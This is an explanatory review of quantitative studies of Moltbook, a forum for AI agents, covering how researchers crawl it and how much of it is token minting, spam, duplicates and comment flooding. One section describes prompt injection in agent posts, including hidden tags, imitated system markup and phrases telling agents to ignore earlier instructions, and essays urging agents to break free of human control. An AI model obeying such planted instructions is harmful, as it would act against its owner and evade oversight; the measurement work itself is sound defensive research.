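# What AI agents post on their own social networks: the quantitative evidence

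## Agent forums and how researchers collect their text

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks for a human owner. People may read the site, but its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote. Matt Schlicht launched it with his co-founder Ben Parr in late January 2026. Accounts differ on whether the launch was on the 27th or the 28th. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports one post from the 27th and 44 from the 28th. Chirper.ai, another AI-only platform, is older, but Moltbook was the first to become widely known.

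Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs continuously on the owner's computer, connects to a language model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and takes requests through a messaging app. Moltbook got its name from Moltbot, which is what the program was called for three days in January 2026.

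On 10 March 2026, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook. Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* that both founders would join Meta's AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The parties did not disclose the price, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. The forum stayed open, and *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) reports no break in the number of daily posts around the date of the announcement.

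The site works much like Reddit. An agent writes a post in a submolt, a topic community such as m/philosophy. Other agents vote the post up or down, comment on it, and reply to each other's comments, forming a tree. The votes give the post a score, which the feed can use for ranking. Approval from other agents also adds to the author's karma, the reputation score on its profile. Agents can follow one another and subscribe to submolts, and every new agent starts out in five default submolts, including m/general. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) justify comparing agents with human users by pointing to how closely the site copies Reddit's design.

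The public first saw Moltbook through screenshots. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) ran in Fortune under a headline about agents who start a religion and plot to overthrow humans. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described browsing the site on 30 January. He found a lot of "science fiction slop" about consciousness, but also useful notes, such as one agent's account of operating an Android phone remotely. The front page counted 3,130 posts that day, less than a tenth of one per cent of the 4,189,979 that De Marzo and colleagues had collected by 6 October. People also share screenshots because they are striking, and some may not show an agent's own idea. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, judged the viral stories to be overwhelmingly human-driven. What does the whole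 body of text contain, and how common are the kinds of posts that made the news?

### One heartbeat cycle

Unlike a Reddit user, who opens the site when they feel like it, an OpenClaw agent visits Moltbook when a timer goes off. The timer and its attached routine are called the heartbeat, and much of what researchers measure on Moltbook depends on how the heartbeat works.

Willison describes the installation. The owner sends the agent a link to skill.md, a file on Moltbook's server with instructions in plain English and some commands to run. The agent follows them, registers an account and hands back a claim link, and the owner posts a tweet to prove ownership. One of the instructions has the agent add a Moltbook entry to HEARTBEAT.md, its own list of recurring tasks. From then on a cycle goes like this:

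1. OpenClaw's scheduler starts a turn of the language model. The default gap between turns is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's documentation.
2. The model reads the task list and reaches the Moltbook entry, which sets a minimum time since the last visit. At launch the minimum was four hours, so an agent on the 30-minute schedule would skip the entry about seven times out of eight. On 5 February Moltbook cut the minimum to 30 minutes.
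3. If enough time has passed, the agent fetches a second file from moltbook.com, confusingly also named heartbeat.md, and follows the text as a checklist.
4. Working down the checklist, it reads the feed, perhaps comments on a post, perhaps writes a post of its own. Each of these actions is a request to Moltbook's API, the interface through which programs read from the site and write to it.
5. The agent records the time of the visit and moves on to its other tasks.

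The owner chooses the language model, writes the agent's standing instructions, sets the interval, and can edit or delete anything in the task list. (In another version of the OpenClaw documentation, the routine is called a "proactive check" and the owner can change its schedule, prompt and model.) The owner can also message the agent at any time and tell it to post something specific. Such a post looks the same as one from the regular cycle, but its timing may reveal the difference, since heartbeats leave regular gaps between posts.

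Moltbook, on the other hand, writes the checklist in step 3, and every agent on the routine fetches the same one. Willison immediately saw the security risk that anyone who takes over the site can give orders to all the agents together. The shared checklist also matters for statistics, because thousands of agents doing the same thing may all be following one line in a file. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, went through 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that every example of how to post used m/general as the destination. In their corpus, m/general holds 63.4% of all posts. The examples can't fully explain that share, because automated token operations were also concentrated there, but neither cause shows that agents prefer general conversation.

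### How a crawler builds a corpus

A corpus here is a collection of posts and comments, along with its collection dates and known gaps. Researchers build one with a crawler, a program that downloads the forum piece by piece through the same API that the agents use. Holtz, for instance, registered an account that never posts and used its access key to read the forum.

De Marzo and colleagues' crawler follows the usual pattern. It polls the list of newest posts and stores any it doesn't already have. For each post, it sends another request for the comments and the post's details, and uses these to assemble author profiles. A crawler reaches older posts by paging backwards through the list. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for *Humans welcome to observe*, dropping any record whose ID they had already stored. They kept the number of comments on each post but not the comments themselves.

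Rate limits are one constraint on collection. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, reports a limit of about 100 requests per minute, or 144,000 a day. Each post needs at least one request for its comments. Ayan's corpus has 371,221 new posts from 9 February, the busiest day for posting, so collecting their comments once would take more than two and a half days.

Comments are the least complete part of the collected data. The API returns about 100 of them per request (1,000 in the first days), and busy threads have far more. Ayan requested the same threads in several sort orders to catch more, and collected 78.8% of the comments that the platform reported, compared with 92.8% of the posts. De Marzo and colleagues page through long threads with repeated requests, but can guarantee a complete record only for posts with fewer than 100 comments. Only 20,564 posts (0.49%) have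 100 or more, but they hold about 62% of all comments. De Marzo and colleagues leave these posts out when they measure the shape and timing of discussions, so those results describe only the smaller threads.

Nested comments, those that answer another comment, are more likely to be missing than others. Zerhoudi and colleagues' regular crawl picked up only some of them, so the team went back over 7,243 busy posts to recover the missing ones. A corpus that loses nested comments will make conversations look flatter than they were. Comment totals are more reliable, because the API reports a count for every post, including posts whose comment texts the crawler never obtained.

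Gautam and colleagues' Moltbook Observatory Archive has the widest gap of this kind. Its collector began fetching comments only on 2 February. Of the 728,759 posts with a comment count of at least one, only 23.8% have any comment text in the archive.

The archive appears to hold a larger share of posts than its makers estimate. Its collector fetches 50 posts every two minutes, or at most 36,000 a day, so Gautam and colleagues estimate that it caught fewer than 10% of the posts made on 9 February. But they also report 371,085 posts for that day, only 136 fewer than Ayan does. If their count comes from the archive, as their description of the statistics implies, the archive has nearly all of that day's posts and their estimate is wrong.

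Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have missed much of the surge. Their busiest posting day is 11 or 12 February, with 148,897 posts. Their daily comments peak at 2.2 million, half Ayan's 4.4 million. Token operations made up nearly all posts on 9 February, so a corpus missing most of that day's posts will understate their share.

De Marzo and colleagues collected essentially every post from the launch weeks, but only about 85% of new posts from June onward. The API shows how many followers an agent has but does not provide the full list of who follows whom, so studies of Moltbook's social network mostly infer links from who comments on whom.

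### The main corpora

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from six collections. All of them begin on 27 January 2026.

| Corpus | Last day covered | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January, morning (3.5 days) | 13,875 | 115,031 | 6,159 who posted or commented |
| Jiang and colleagues | 31 January, midnight | 44,411 | counts only | 12,684 who created a post or submolt |
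| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March (40 days) | 1,312,238 | 6,706,016 | 120,811 who posted |
| Ayan | 29 March (61 days) | 2,194,643 | 11,248,895 | 175,036 |
| Observatory Archive (Gautam and colleagues) | 14 April (78 days) | 2,615,098 | 1,213,007 | 175,886 who posted |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October (eight months) | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 who posted or commented |

The agent counts are far below the membership figures in the press because most accounts never write anything. De Marzo and colleagues counted 184,909 active agents, about 12% of 1.5 million registered accounts. That registration figure dates from the first weeks, but by June the site claimed 2.9 million accounts. Using that figure would roughly halve the share.

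Small differences in collection dates change the early counts a lot. Holtz's data end at 11:30 on 31 January and Jiang and colleagues' at midnight that night, and the number of posts more than tripled in those twelve and a half hours. Jiang and colleagues count 10,854 submolts by the end of 30 January, but Holtz counts only 4,532 half a day later. Holtz's scrape may have missed the 6,985 submolts that agents created within one hour on the evening of 30 January.

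Much of the text in the long corpora comes from the early months. The platform reported 2.36 million posts by 29 March, more than half of what De Marzo and colleagues had collected by October. An average over "eight months of Moltbook" therefore largely reflects February and March.

Cleaning changes the figures as well. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) covers the period to 8 February and removes posts repeated verbatim more than 1,000 times. Of the remaining 290,251 posts, 81% have comments, compared with 28% in Ayan's uncleaned corpus. Both the cleaning and the earlier cut-off, one day before the large surge in posts, contribute to this difference, but the two percentages alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

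Not all the studies are independent. *Interaction Theater* (2026) merges three public snapshots into a corpus of 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments. One is an early version of the Observatory Archive. Another, with about 290,000 posts and 1.84 million comments, matches the corpus of *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* so closely that it is almost certainly the same crawl. Shared data may therefore explain part of any agreement between those two papers.

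### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Nobody can read four million posts, so many of the Moltbook studies use embeddings to compare what texts are about. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embeddings can match posts that make the same point in different words, which counting shared words does poorly.

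Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the first number of *a* times the first of *b*, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

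Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose "I forget everything when my session ends" has the embedding (4, 3), "My memory resets overnight" has (3, 4), and "Buy this token before it doubles" has (4, −3). As a vector, each has length 5. The first two texts score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, although the only word they share is "my". The first and third score (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28.

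Zerhoudi and colleagues use this measure to extend topic labels from 44,376 posts to millions of other texts. They use the labelled posts to find 20 typical points in the embedding space for each topic, then give every other text the topic of the most similar point. They credit the original labels to two human experts, but the set appears to be the one from Jiang and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-5.2 label the posts and checked it against a sample of 381 that people had labelled. Zerhoudi and colleagues also use cosine similarity to spot repetition. The comments of one very active account have an average similarity to one another of 0.934, which suggests a template with small changes, while those of another average 0.337.

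However, there is no universal score above which two texts count as "similar". Some embedding models give higher scores than others, and two unrelated Moltbook posts may score well above zero just because both are by agents writing about agents. Ayan therefore tests whether comments relate to the posts above them by comparing real comment-post pairs with random ones.

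## Token minting, spam and injected instructions as shares of all posts

Any percentage of Moltbook posts depends on what counts as a post. Moltbook stores a one-line command that claims 100 units of a cryptocurrency as one post, just like an essay about memory, and crawlers download both. These commands outnumber everything that agents write in ordinary language, so researchers who include them are mostly measuring commands rather than conversation. Excluding them requires a rule for recognising them.

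### How MBC-20 turns posts into tokens

Most of the commands follow the MBC-20 protocol. Outside developers adapted it from BRC-20, a method of creating tokens on Bitcoin by writing short texts into transactions and leaving the bookkeeping to a separate program. MBC-20 uses Moltbook posts instead of transactions. Ayan describes four operations. A deploy post creates a token with a short name and a maximum supply. A mint post claims part of that supply for the agent that posts it. A link post connects the agent's account to a wallet on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. A transfer post sends tokens from one wallet to another.

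Moltbook only stores these texts. A separate website, the indexer, reads them and credits the tokens to the agents, and agents with a linked wallet can claim theirs on the blockchain. Nearly all of the traffic is minting. Since each mint requires a new post, an owner who wants more tokens has a reason to make the agent post as often as the site allows. Ayan found at least 29 tokens, with names such as CLAW, GPT and MOLT.

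Ayan's filter looks for MBC-20 operations, commands that launch a token through some other service, and wallet registrations, which consist of a token symbol, a wallet address and a cryptographic signature. (Ayan mentions four components but describes only these three.) It labels 1,378,864 of the 2,194,643 posts, or 62.8%, as transactional. The other 815,779 posts are conversational and have a median length of 630 characters, compared with 78 for the transactional posts.

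Token operations and conversational posts come mostly from different agents. Of the 172,738 agents that posted anything, 109,959 posted only token operations, 56,417 posted only conversation and 6,362 did both. Ayan gives the overlap as 3.7% of all posting agents (3.6% in the paper's introduction). However, the agents that did both are about 10% of those that ever wrote a conversational post, so the separation is less complete than the 3.7% figure suggests.

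Of the agents that posted both token operations and conversation, 58% started with token operations. Ayan also compared the first and second halves of each agent's activity for the 2,436 that were active over at least a week. Conversation's share of posts rose for 59.1% of them and fell for 19.0%. Perhaps owners set their agents up for minting and gave them something else to do when minting paid less. But minting declined across the whole site after mid-February, so conversation's share would have risen even if agents' conversational posting hadn't changed.

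### What the mixture does to averages

Only 28% of the posts in Ayan's corpus have a comment, which makes Moltbook look like a place where agents mostly ignore each other. The figure is an average of two very different rates: 8.2% of transactional posts have a comment, and 61.3% of conversational posts do. Weighting each rate by its share of posts gives the overall figure:

0.628 × 8.2% + 0.372 × 61.3% = 5.1% + 22.8% ≈ 28%

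Neither kind of post has a rate near 28%. The overall rate also changes with the mix of posts, even if agents treat each kind as before. On 9 February, 96% of new posts were transactional, and with that mix the same two rates would give an overall rate of about 10%. The overall average of 5.13 comments per post likewise combines 1.33 for transactional posts with 11.54 for conversational ones.

The right denominator depends on the question. Every post counts when measuring the load on Moltbook's servers, but a measure of how often agents answer each other should exclude token operations, since nobody posts them to get an answer.

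Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 64.1% of the posts in m/general are minting posts, and that without them the submolt's share of all posts would fall from 63% to about 23%. That calculation removes the minting posts from m/general but leaves them in the total. Removing them from both gives 38%, although the total still includes minting posts in other submolts. In Ayan's corpus, about 66% of m/general is transactional, but when transactional posts are excluded from every submolt, m/general still has roughly 58% of the conversational posts that remain. Minting therefore explains little of m/general's dominance, and its place as the default destination in Moltbook's posting examples is a more plausible cause.

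### Keyword, payload and submolt rules

Other teams have used different rules to find crypto content. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched an early version of the Observatory Archive for keywords. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, excluded whole submolts that agents used for minting because they wanted to compare agents' conversation with people's. The table shows what each rule yields.

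| Study | Period | What the rule counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | Posts that carry out a token operation | 62.8% of all posts |
| Gautam and colleagues | 27 January to 14 April | Posts that match any of eight groups of crypto patterns | 64.1% of all posts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | Posts with at least one crypto keyword | 55.5% of all posts |
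| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | Minting posts in m/general | 64.1% of m/general, 40.6% of all posts |
| Hua and colleagues | 27 January to 16 March | Posts in minting submolts and in submolts with almost no comments | 21.1% of all posts |

The figure of 64.1% appears twice by coincidence, with different numerators and denominators.

Keyword matching is the loosest counting rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that one of their keywords, MOLT, is also part of the platform's name. It appears in 44,094 posts, but only 35 explicitly discuss the $MOLT token. Without this keyword, the share of posts counted as crypto would be 23.5% if none of the 44,094 contained another crypto word, and would stay at 55.5% if all of them did. The keyword CLAW may have the same problem, since it is part of "OpenClaw".

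Gautam and colleagues use more specific patterns, which match token symbols with a dollar sign, wallet and blockchain terms, contract addresses and promotional language. These patterns can count an essay about the price of Bitcoin the same way as a mint command. Ayan's filter leaves such essays among the conversational posts, about 86,000 of which deal with cryptocurrency and finance. Adding these to the token operations would raise Ayan's 62.8% to about 67%. The two studies' headline figures are close but measure different things, and Gautam and colleagues haven't tested how often their patterns are wrong.

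A rule based on the payload, the machine-readable part of a post, avoids most of this problem because posts rarely contain a valid mint command by accident. The rule can still miss token operations in a format the researcher didn't know about, or count a post that merely quotes a command. Ayan states that both kinds of error are small but gives no figures.

Hua and colleagues removed five named minting channels and every submolt with fewer than 0.05 comments per post, 449,161 posts in all. In a random sample of 1,500 of the remaining 1,677,577 posts, 860 (57.3%) still carried an MBC-20 payload. The exclusion missed so many because, by Ayan's counts, around two thirds of all token operations are in m/general, and excluding that submolt would also remove most of the conversation.

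Of the 860 posts, 648 contained only a payload. The other 212 were mass-produced articles with a mint command at the end, and it isn't obvious whether to count them as transactional. Scaling up the sample, and assuming that all the excluded posts were token operations, gives a transactional share of about 66% if the mixed posts count and 55% if they don't. Ayan's 62.8%, which covers two more weeks and comes from a different method, lies between the two. This agreement is decent evidence that well over half of the posts in the first two months were token operations.

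The leftover payloads also changed Hua and colleagues' main result. They define gossip as a judgement about someone absent from the discussion, and found it in 37 of the 1,500 posts (2.5%). None of those 37 carried a payload, so the rate among the 640 posts without one is 5.8%. They compared the agents with people on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. When gossip about human celebrities is excluded on both sites, people gossip 6 times as often as agents in the full sample, but only 2.6 times as often as agents in the posts without a payload.

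### Spam flags

Moltbook marks some posts and comments as spam. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' corpus, it marked 131,657 posts (10.0%) and 72,342 comments (1.1%). The share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% in the week before 25 February to 15.6% in the week after, by which time Moltbook had introduced puzzles for agents to solve before their posts became visible.

The spam flag does not detect minting in general. The same corpus has about 533,000 minting posts in m/general alone, and even if every flagged post were one of them, three quarters would have no flag. In February, Moltbook told agents to keep crypto promotion out of m/general, but that instruction is separate from the spam flag.

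Researchers' definitions of spam and low quality give very different shares. Gautam and colleagues call a post duplicate spam if the same account has used its title more than once, which covers 14.3% of posts. This measures repetition rather than whether a post is unwanted, so it would include a weekly report with a fixed title but miss a new advertisement. Zerhoudi and colleagues' topic label for spam covers repeated test posts and flooding, which make up 1.6% of the posts and comments they labelled. *Behind the Prompt*, a paper from the same group by Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), rejects 51.3% of posts from the first 12 days as low quality. Its standard is whether a text would be suitable for training a language model, so plenty of harmless small talk could fail. This group's work could therefore be cited to claim that either half or 2% of Moltbook is spam.

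### Posts that contain instructions

An injected instruction, usually called a prompt injection, is text placed in a post to make an agent that reads it carry out a command. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* applies the term to any post, comment or private message written so that a model treats it as instructions. A forum for agents is an obvious place to try this because an agent reading its feed receives other agents' posts in the same text as its owner's instructions and Moltbook's checklist, and a language model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey.

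Published figures for injected instructions range from a fraction of 1% to almost 19% of posts, depending on whether they count every post that contains an instruction, only attacks, or only attacks that an agent obeyed.

One of the highest figures, 18.4%, relies on a very broad definition of instructions. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts from the Observatory Archive for words that might prompt an action, including "do", "use", "run", "should", "must" and "how to". They scored each post by dividing the number of matches by the post's length, and classified the 7,173 posts that scored above zero as action-inducing. This method would count harmless instructions, such as a recipe, and sentences that don't instruct anyone, such as "I don't know what I should feel".

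The share is oddly low, since a typical conversational post has around a hundred words and few people could write that much without "do" or "use". Either many of the posts were very short or the search was narrower than described. The figure is not an estimate of how many posts are dangerous, although Manik and Wang call their measure a risk score.

### Posts that look like attacks

Gautam and colleagues search for injections using 11 patterns of typical wording. The patterns cover direct appeals to any agent reading the post, commands for Moltbook's API, imitations of the markup around system instructions, hidden tags, and commands to ignore earlier instructions. They match 9,247 of 2,615,098 posts (0.35%), written by 1,746 agents. Excluding crypto-related posts from the denominator would raise the share to at most 1%.

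Matching posts by their wording can miscount attacks, because it flags agents that quote an injection to warn others and misses scams written in polite, original prose. *Behind the Prompt* finds injection-related content in 1.5% of posts, four times the Archive's rate, but this figure counts references to the technique, including discussions of how to defend against it.

In the most quoted comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that social engineering makes up 31.9% of attacks and prompt injection only 3.7%. These are shares of 15,915 pattern matches, so 3.7% is about 590 matches among 483,065 posts and comments, or 0.12%. The largest category, at 61.5%, is "API injection", but agents use the site through an API, so many harmless posts will contain API commands.

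The categories are also loose. The paper's example of prompt injection is a post about a flaw in the voting system, with code to exploit it. That may well be harmful, but it isn't an attempt to give instructions to the model reading the post. A separate scan in the same paper found 5,105 "agent manipulation" matches, which include phrases for overriding earlier instructions. This is nearly nine times the number of prompt injections in the main analysis.

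Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but the two percentages only show that their patterns matched social engineering more often. The high scores they cite for such posts are evidence of engagement, which is a separate question. Their main examples of social engineering are essays urging agents to free themselves from human control. The counts don't show that these essays changed what any agent did.

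Broader keywords can produce a much higher share. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026), a write-up of a master's project, reports injections in 10.07% of 137,014 posts and comments, but its categories include embedded marketing, which most people would call advertising. Keane gives 18.85% for an earlier, smaller collection and attributes the excess to one account that wrote 27% of the injections in it. But the counts for that collection, 4,209 of 47,735 items, give a rate of 8.8%, which is slightly lower than the rate in the larger collection and leaves no excess to explain.

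Using the same method, Keane found rates of 0.5% on Clawk and 2.51% on 4claw, two other platforms for agents, and attributes the differences to how the platforms are built. That explanation is at best a guess, because the samples had only about 10,000 and 5,000 items, and a single busy account could shift either rate.

The best available figure for actual attacks is 1.48% of posts, from 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026). Analysts at the AI security company used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February. The model labelled 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious, which happens to be almost the same as Manik and Wang's figure. Most of these were manipulative rhetoric (12.88% of all posts classified), the category on which human reviewers most often disagreed with the model.

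Only 3,378 posts received the malicious label, which 10a Labs reserves for content such as scams, theft of login details, and instructions to run harmful commands or install untrusted add-ons. A cybersecurity expert reviewed these posts and confirmed signs of a technical threat. This makes the figure more credible than any keyword count, although it includes scams that involve no injected instructions. The collection also holds only about a fifth of the posts that existed by then, and 10a Labs doesn't show that the sample is representative.

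At a share of 1.48%, an agent that reads 50 posts picked at random would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one such post. At the Archive's rate of 0.35%, the chance would be 16%. Real feeds aren't random, so actual exposure could be higher or lower.

### Whether agents obeyed

None of these shares measures how often agents obey injected instructions. An agent would carry out such an instruction on its owner's computer or through its owner's accounts, which may leave no trace on the forum. Manik and Wang say they don't know whether any agent followed the instructions they counted.

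They find more comments with cautionary words such as "unsafe" and "risky" under action-inducing posts than under others, and interpret this as agents enforcing norms. A simpler possibility is that these comments are just staying on topic, since posts about security tend both to contain commands and to discuss risk.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring obedience. They sorted the replies to posts flagged as attacks and classed 4.9% as compliant, 7.5% as defensive (warnings or reports), 17.0% as philosophical engagement and the rest as neutral. These figures cover only what agents wrote. A reply agreeing with an essay about autonomy counts as compliant even if the agent took no action, and an agent that silently ran a command would not appear in the data.

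Zhang and colleagues describe a post in m/security that provides a better test. It contained an invisible comment asking any agent that read it to reply with a particular word and its username. The request was harmless, and an agent that complied would have left visible proof. They don't report how many agents replied that way.

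## Duplicate posts, templates and comment flooding

Besides repeated token operations, Moltbook has accounts that post the same greeting, advertisement or compliment hundreds or thousands of times. Comments repeat even more than posts do. Published estimates of the duplicate share range from about 2% to 51%, mostly because researchers counted different things over different days.

### Exact duplicates, templates and near-duplicates

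An exact duplicate is a text identical to another in the corpus. A program can find exact duplicates by computing a hash of each text and looking for repeated hashes. A hash is a short string that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for any others. This method is fast, but it misses copies that differ by even one character.

Hashing misses filled-in templates, which keep a fixed wording and change a name, number or link. For example, "Great post, Ada! Check m/shells today" and the same message addressed to Bo have different hashes. Measures of word overlap, such as Jaccard similarity, can catch these templates. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. For these two messages it is 5/7, or 0.71.

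A near-duplicate is any text that differs only slightly from another, whether or not a template produced it, but "slightly" has no agreed meaning. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) contrasts strict definitions, which let two web pages differ only in details such as timestamps and message IDs, with a looser one that requires only that both pages give a reader the same information.

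An even looser test uses embeddings and counts two texts as near-duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95. This catches reworded copies, but also texts that make the same point independently, like the two invented posts about lost memory that scored 0.96 in the earlier example.

Comparing every pair of posts is impractical, since four million posts form about eight trillion pairs. SimHash avoids this by giving each text a fingerprint, typically 64 bits long, so that similar texts have fingerprints that differ in only a few bits. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues used it to match posts whose fingerprints differed by at most three bits. They describe this as removing exact duplicates, but it would catch near-duplicates too. They still report that a third of their posts are duplicates, so presumably they counted them before the removal or never removed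 them from the published corpus.

A crawler can also store the same comment more than once. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 14,225 comment IDs that appeared two to four times, and dropped the surplus records (0.2% of the total). Removing duplicates by ID, rather than by text, keeps the repeated comments that an agent actually posted.

### Why the published rates differ

The table gives the main rates for exact duplicates. *The Lobster Tank*, an online analysis of 199,879 posts, reports the share of unique posts, so its figures in the table are 100% minus that share.

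| Source | Period | Unit | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27 to 31 January | Posts and comments | 34.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | Posts | 20.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January to 5 February | Comments | 51.2% |
| *The Lobster Tank* | 28 January to 5 February | Posts | 20.8% |
| *The Lobster Tank* | 6 to 20 February | Posts | 2.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, *Behind the Prompt* | 28 January to 8 February | Posts | 32.9% |

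The measured share of duplicates can depend heavily on the counting rule. In an invented corpus of 100 posts, where one text appears 30 times and the other 70 posts are all different, 30% of posts share their text with another post, but only 1 of the 71 distinct texts (1.4%) is repeated.

- If every copy counts as a duplicate, the rate is 30%. If the first copy counts as an original, it is 29%.
- If 25 of the copies are in a submolt that the crawler skipped, 5 of the remaining 75 posts are duplicates, or 6.7%.
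- If the corpus also includes 300 comments, 180 of them copies of one sentence, the rate is 210 out of 400, or 52.5%.

Whether the first copy counts as a duplicate matters more when copies come in small groups. If 15 texts each appear twice among 100 messages, the duplicate share is 30% when first copies count and 15% when they don't. Holtz doesn't say whether the 34.1% includes first copies.

Holtz's rate of 34.1% is close to the 32.9% in *Behind the Prompt* because of the units counted, although the two measure different things. Holtz pools posts and comments, and 89% of the messages are comments, so the rate mostly describes comments, while the rate in *Behind the Prompt* describes only posts. Pooling Zhang and colleagues' posts and comments in the same way gives about 42%, which is not the rate for either type. One comment text accounts for 10,637 of the duplicates in their data.

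The duplicate rates also depend on the dates each study covers. Up to 5 February, Zhang and colleagues and *The Lobster Tank* report almost the same rate for posts. *Behind the Prompt* runs three days longer, probably far enough into the rise of token minting to push its rate up. The crawl behind *The Lobster Tank* evidently missed that surge. It has only 57,051 posts for the 15 days after 5 February, while Ayan collected more than six times as many for 9 February alone, nearly all of them token operations. *The Lobster Tank* reports that duplicates nearly vanished after 5 February and concludes that the spam had left, but its 2.3% can't describe the platform as a whole.

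Some sources also cite a duplicate rate of about 3%, from a crawl of 98,353 posts in 100 submolts that ended on 2 February. That looks too low, because 10a Labs attributes 7,179 posts from 31 January to two spam campaigns, a number equal to 7.3% of the crawl. Either the crawl missed most of these posts or their wording varied too much for exact matching to detect them.

The most copied message in Holtz's list begins "we are drowning in text" and appears 2,623 times, followed by an advertisement for a Trump-themed token with 2,050 copies. Holtz writes that seven such templates account for 16.1% of all messages, but the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, which is 7.5%.

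Holtz also concludes that agents copy templates verbatim rather than adapt them, because only 0.20% of randomly sampled pairs of unique messages have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5. Random pairs are a weak test of this. If 100 templates each produced 0.45% of the unique messages, 45% of those messages would be near-duplicates, but two random messages would have only a 0.2% chance of coming from the same template. Comparing each message with its closest match would show whether agents adapt templates. Holtz's list includes a variant of the Trump advertisement with 715 copies, so at least one spammer did adapt a template.

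*Interaction Theater* uses file compression to measure how much each agent repeats itself. Two nearly identical comments compressed together take up hardly more space than one, so their compression distance is close to 0. For unrelated comments, it is close to 1. For each agent with at least ten comments, the paper averages this distance over 30 random pairs of that agent's comments. About 67.5% of these agents score 0.8 or higher, meaning that their comments vary a lot, and only 3.6% score below 0.5.

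Most comments could still be duplicates, because the 3.6% is a share of agents, and a few accounts write a huge number of comments. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because elsewhere the same paper rejects compression distance for comparing comments with posts because it is unreliable for short texts. The typical comment has only 22 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Comment flooding

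In comment flooding, a few accounts leave large numbers of comments under one post. De Marzo and colleagues noticed it from comment counts such as 505, 1,005 and 1,505, which they attribute to scripts hitting the site's rate limits. *Interaction Theater* found one agent that commented 1,002 times on a single post.

De Marzo and colleagues exclude flooded posts with two rules, which they apply to posts with at least five stored comments:

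1. Fewer than 50% of the comments have unique text.
2. The number of different authors is less than 20% of the number of comments.

The filter has two rules, and it is unclear whether a post has to meet one or both. It catches 33,578 posts (0.8% of the total), which have roughly 10 million of the 19.6 million stored comments. Comments are similarly concentrated in Ayan's data, where 3,504 posts (0.16%) have 52.8% of the comments, most of them short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. Ayan selected these threads by size rather than by repetition. Their real share of comments is probably higher, because Ayan collected only a sample of the comments in the largest threads.

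In De Marzo and colleagues' data, removing the flooded posts cuts the average number of comments per post from 4.7 to 2.3. Removing the largest threads from Ayan's data similarly cuts it from 5.1 to 2.4. The two corpora overlap in time, but their different selection methods make the agreement more convincing.

Flooding can distort averages over comments even more, because fewer than 1% of posts hold about half of all comments. Suppose 60% of ordinary comments address the post above them but only 10% of flood comments do. A random sample of all comments would give about 35%, which describes neither group. A researcher can drop the flooded posts, or calculate the rate for each post and then average across posts that have comments. The second method reduces the flooded posts to about 2% of the weight. Moltbook's own spam flag can't replace these corrections, because it marks only about 1% of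 comments.

The filter can also remove real conversations. Two agents who exchange 11 comments under a post have an author share of 2/11, or 18%, so they fall under the second rule. If that rule alone is enough to exclude a discussion, De Marzo and colleagues' results on the shape of discussions leave out every long dialogue between two agents.

A check for repeated text would miss the flooding by four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, to which Li traced 32.4% of the comments in a two-week corpus. Their texts were more varied than usual, with an average cosine similarity of 0.157 within an account, compared with 0.258 for other commenters. Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp date from 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. (The paper's abstract describes "sub-second coordination", but in the body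 the sub-second gaps are between successive comments by the same account.) The author rule catches these accounts only where they dominate a thread.

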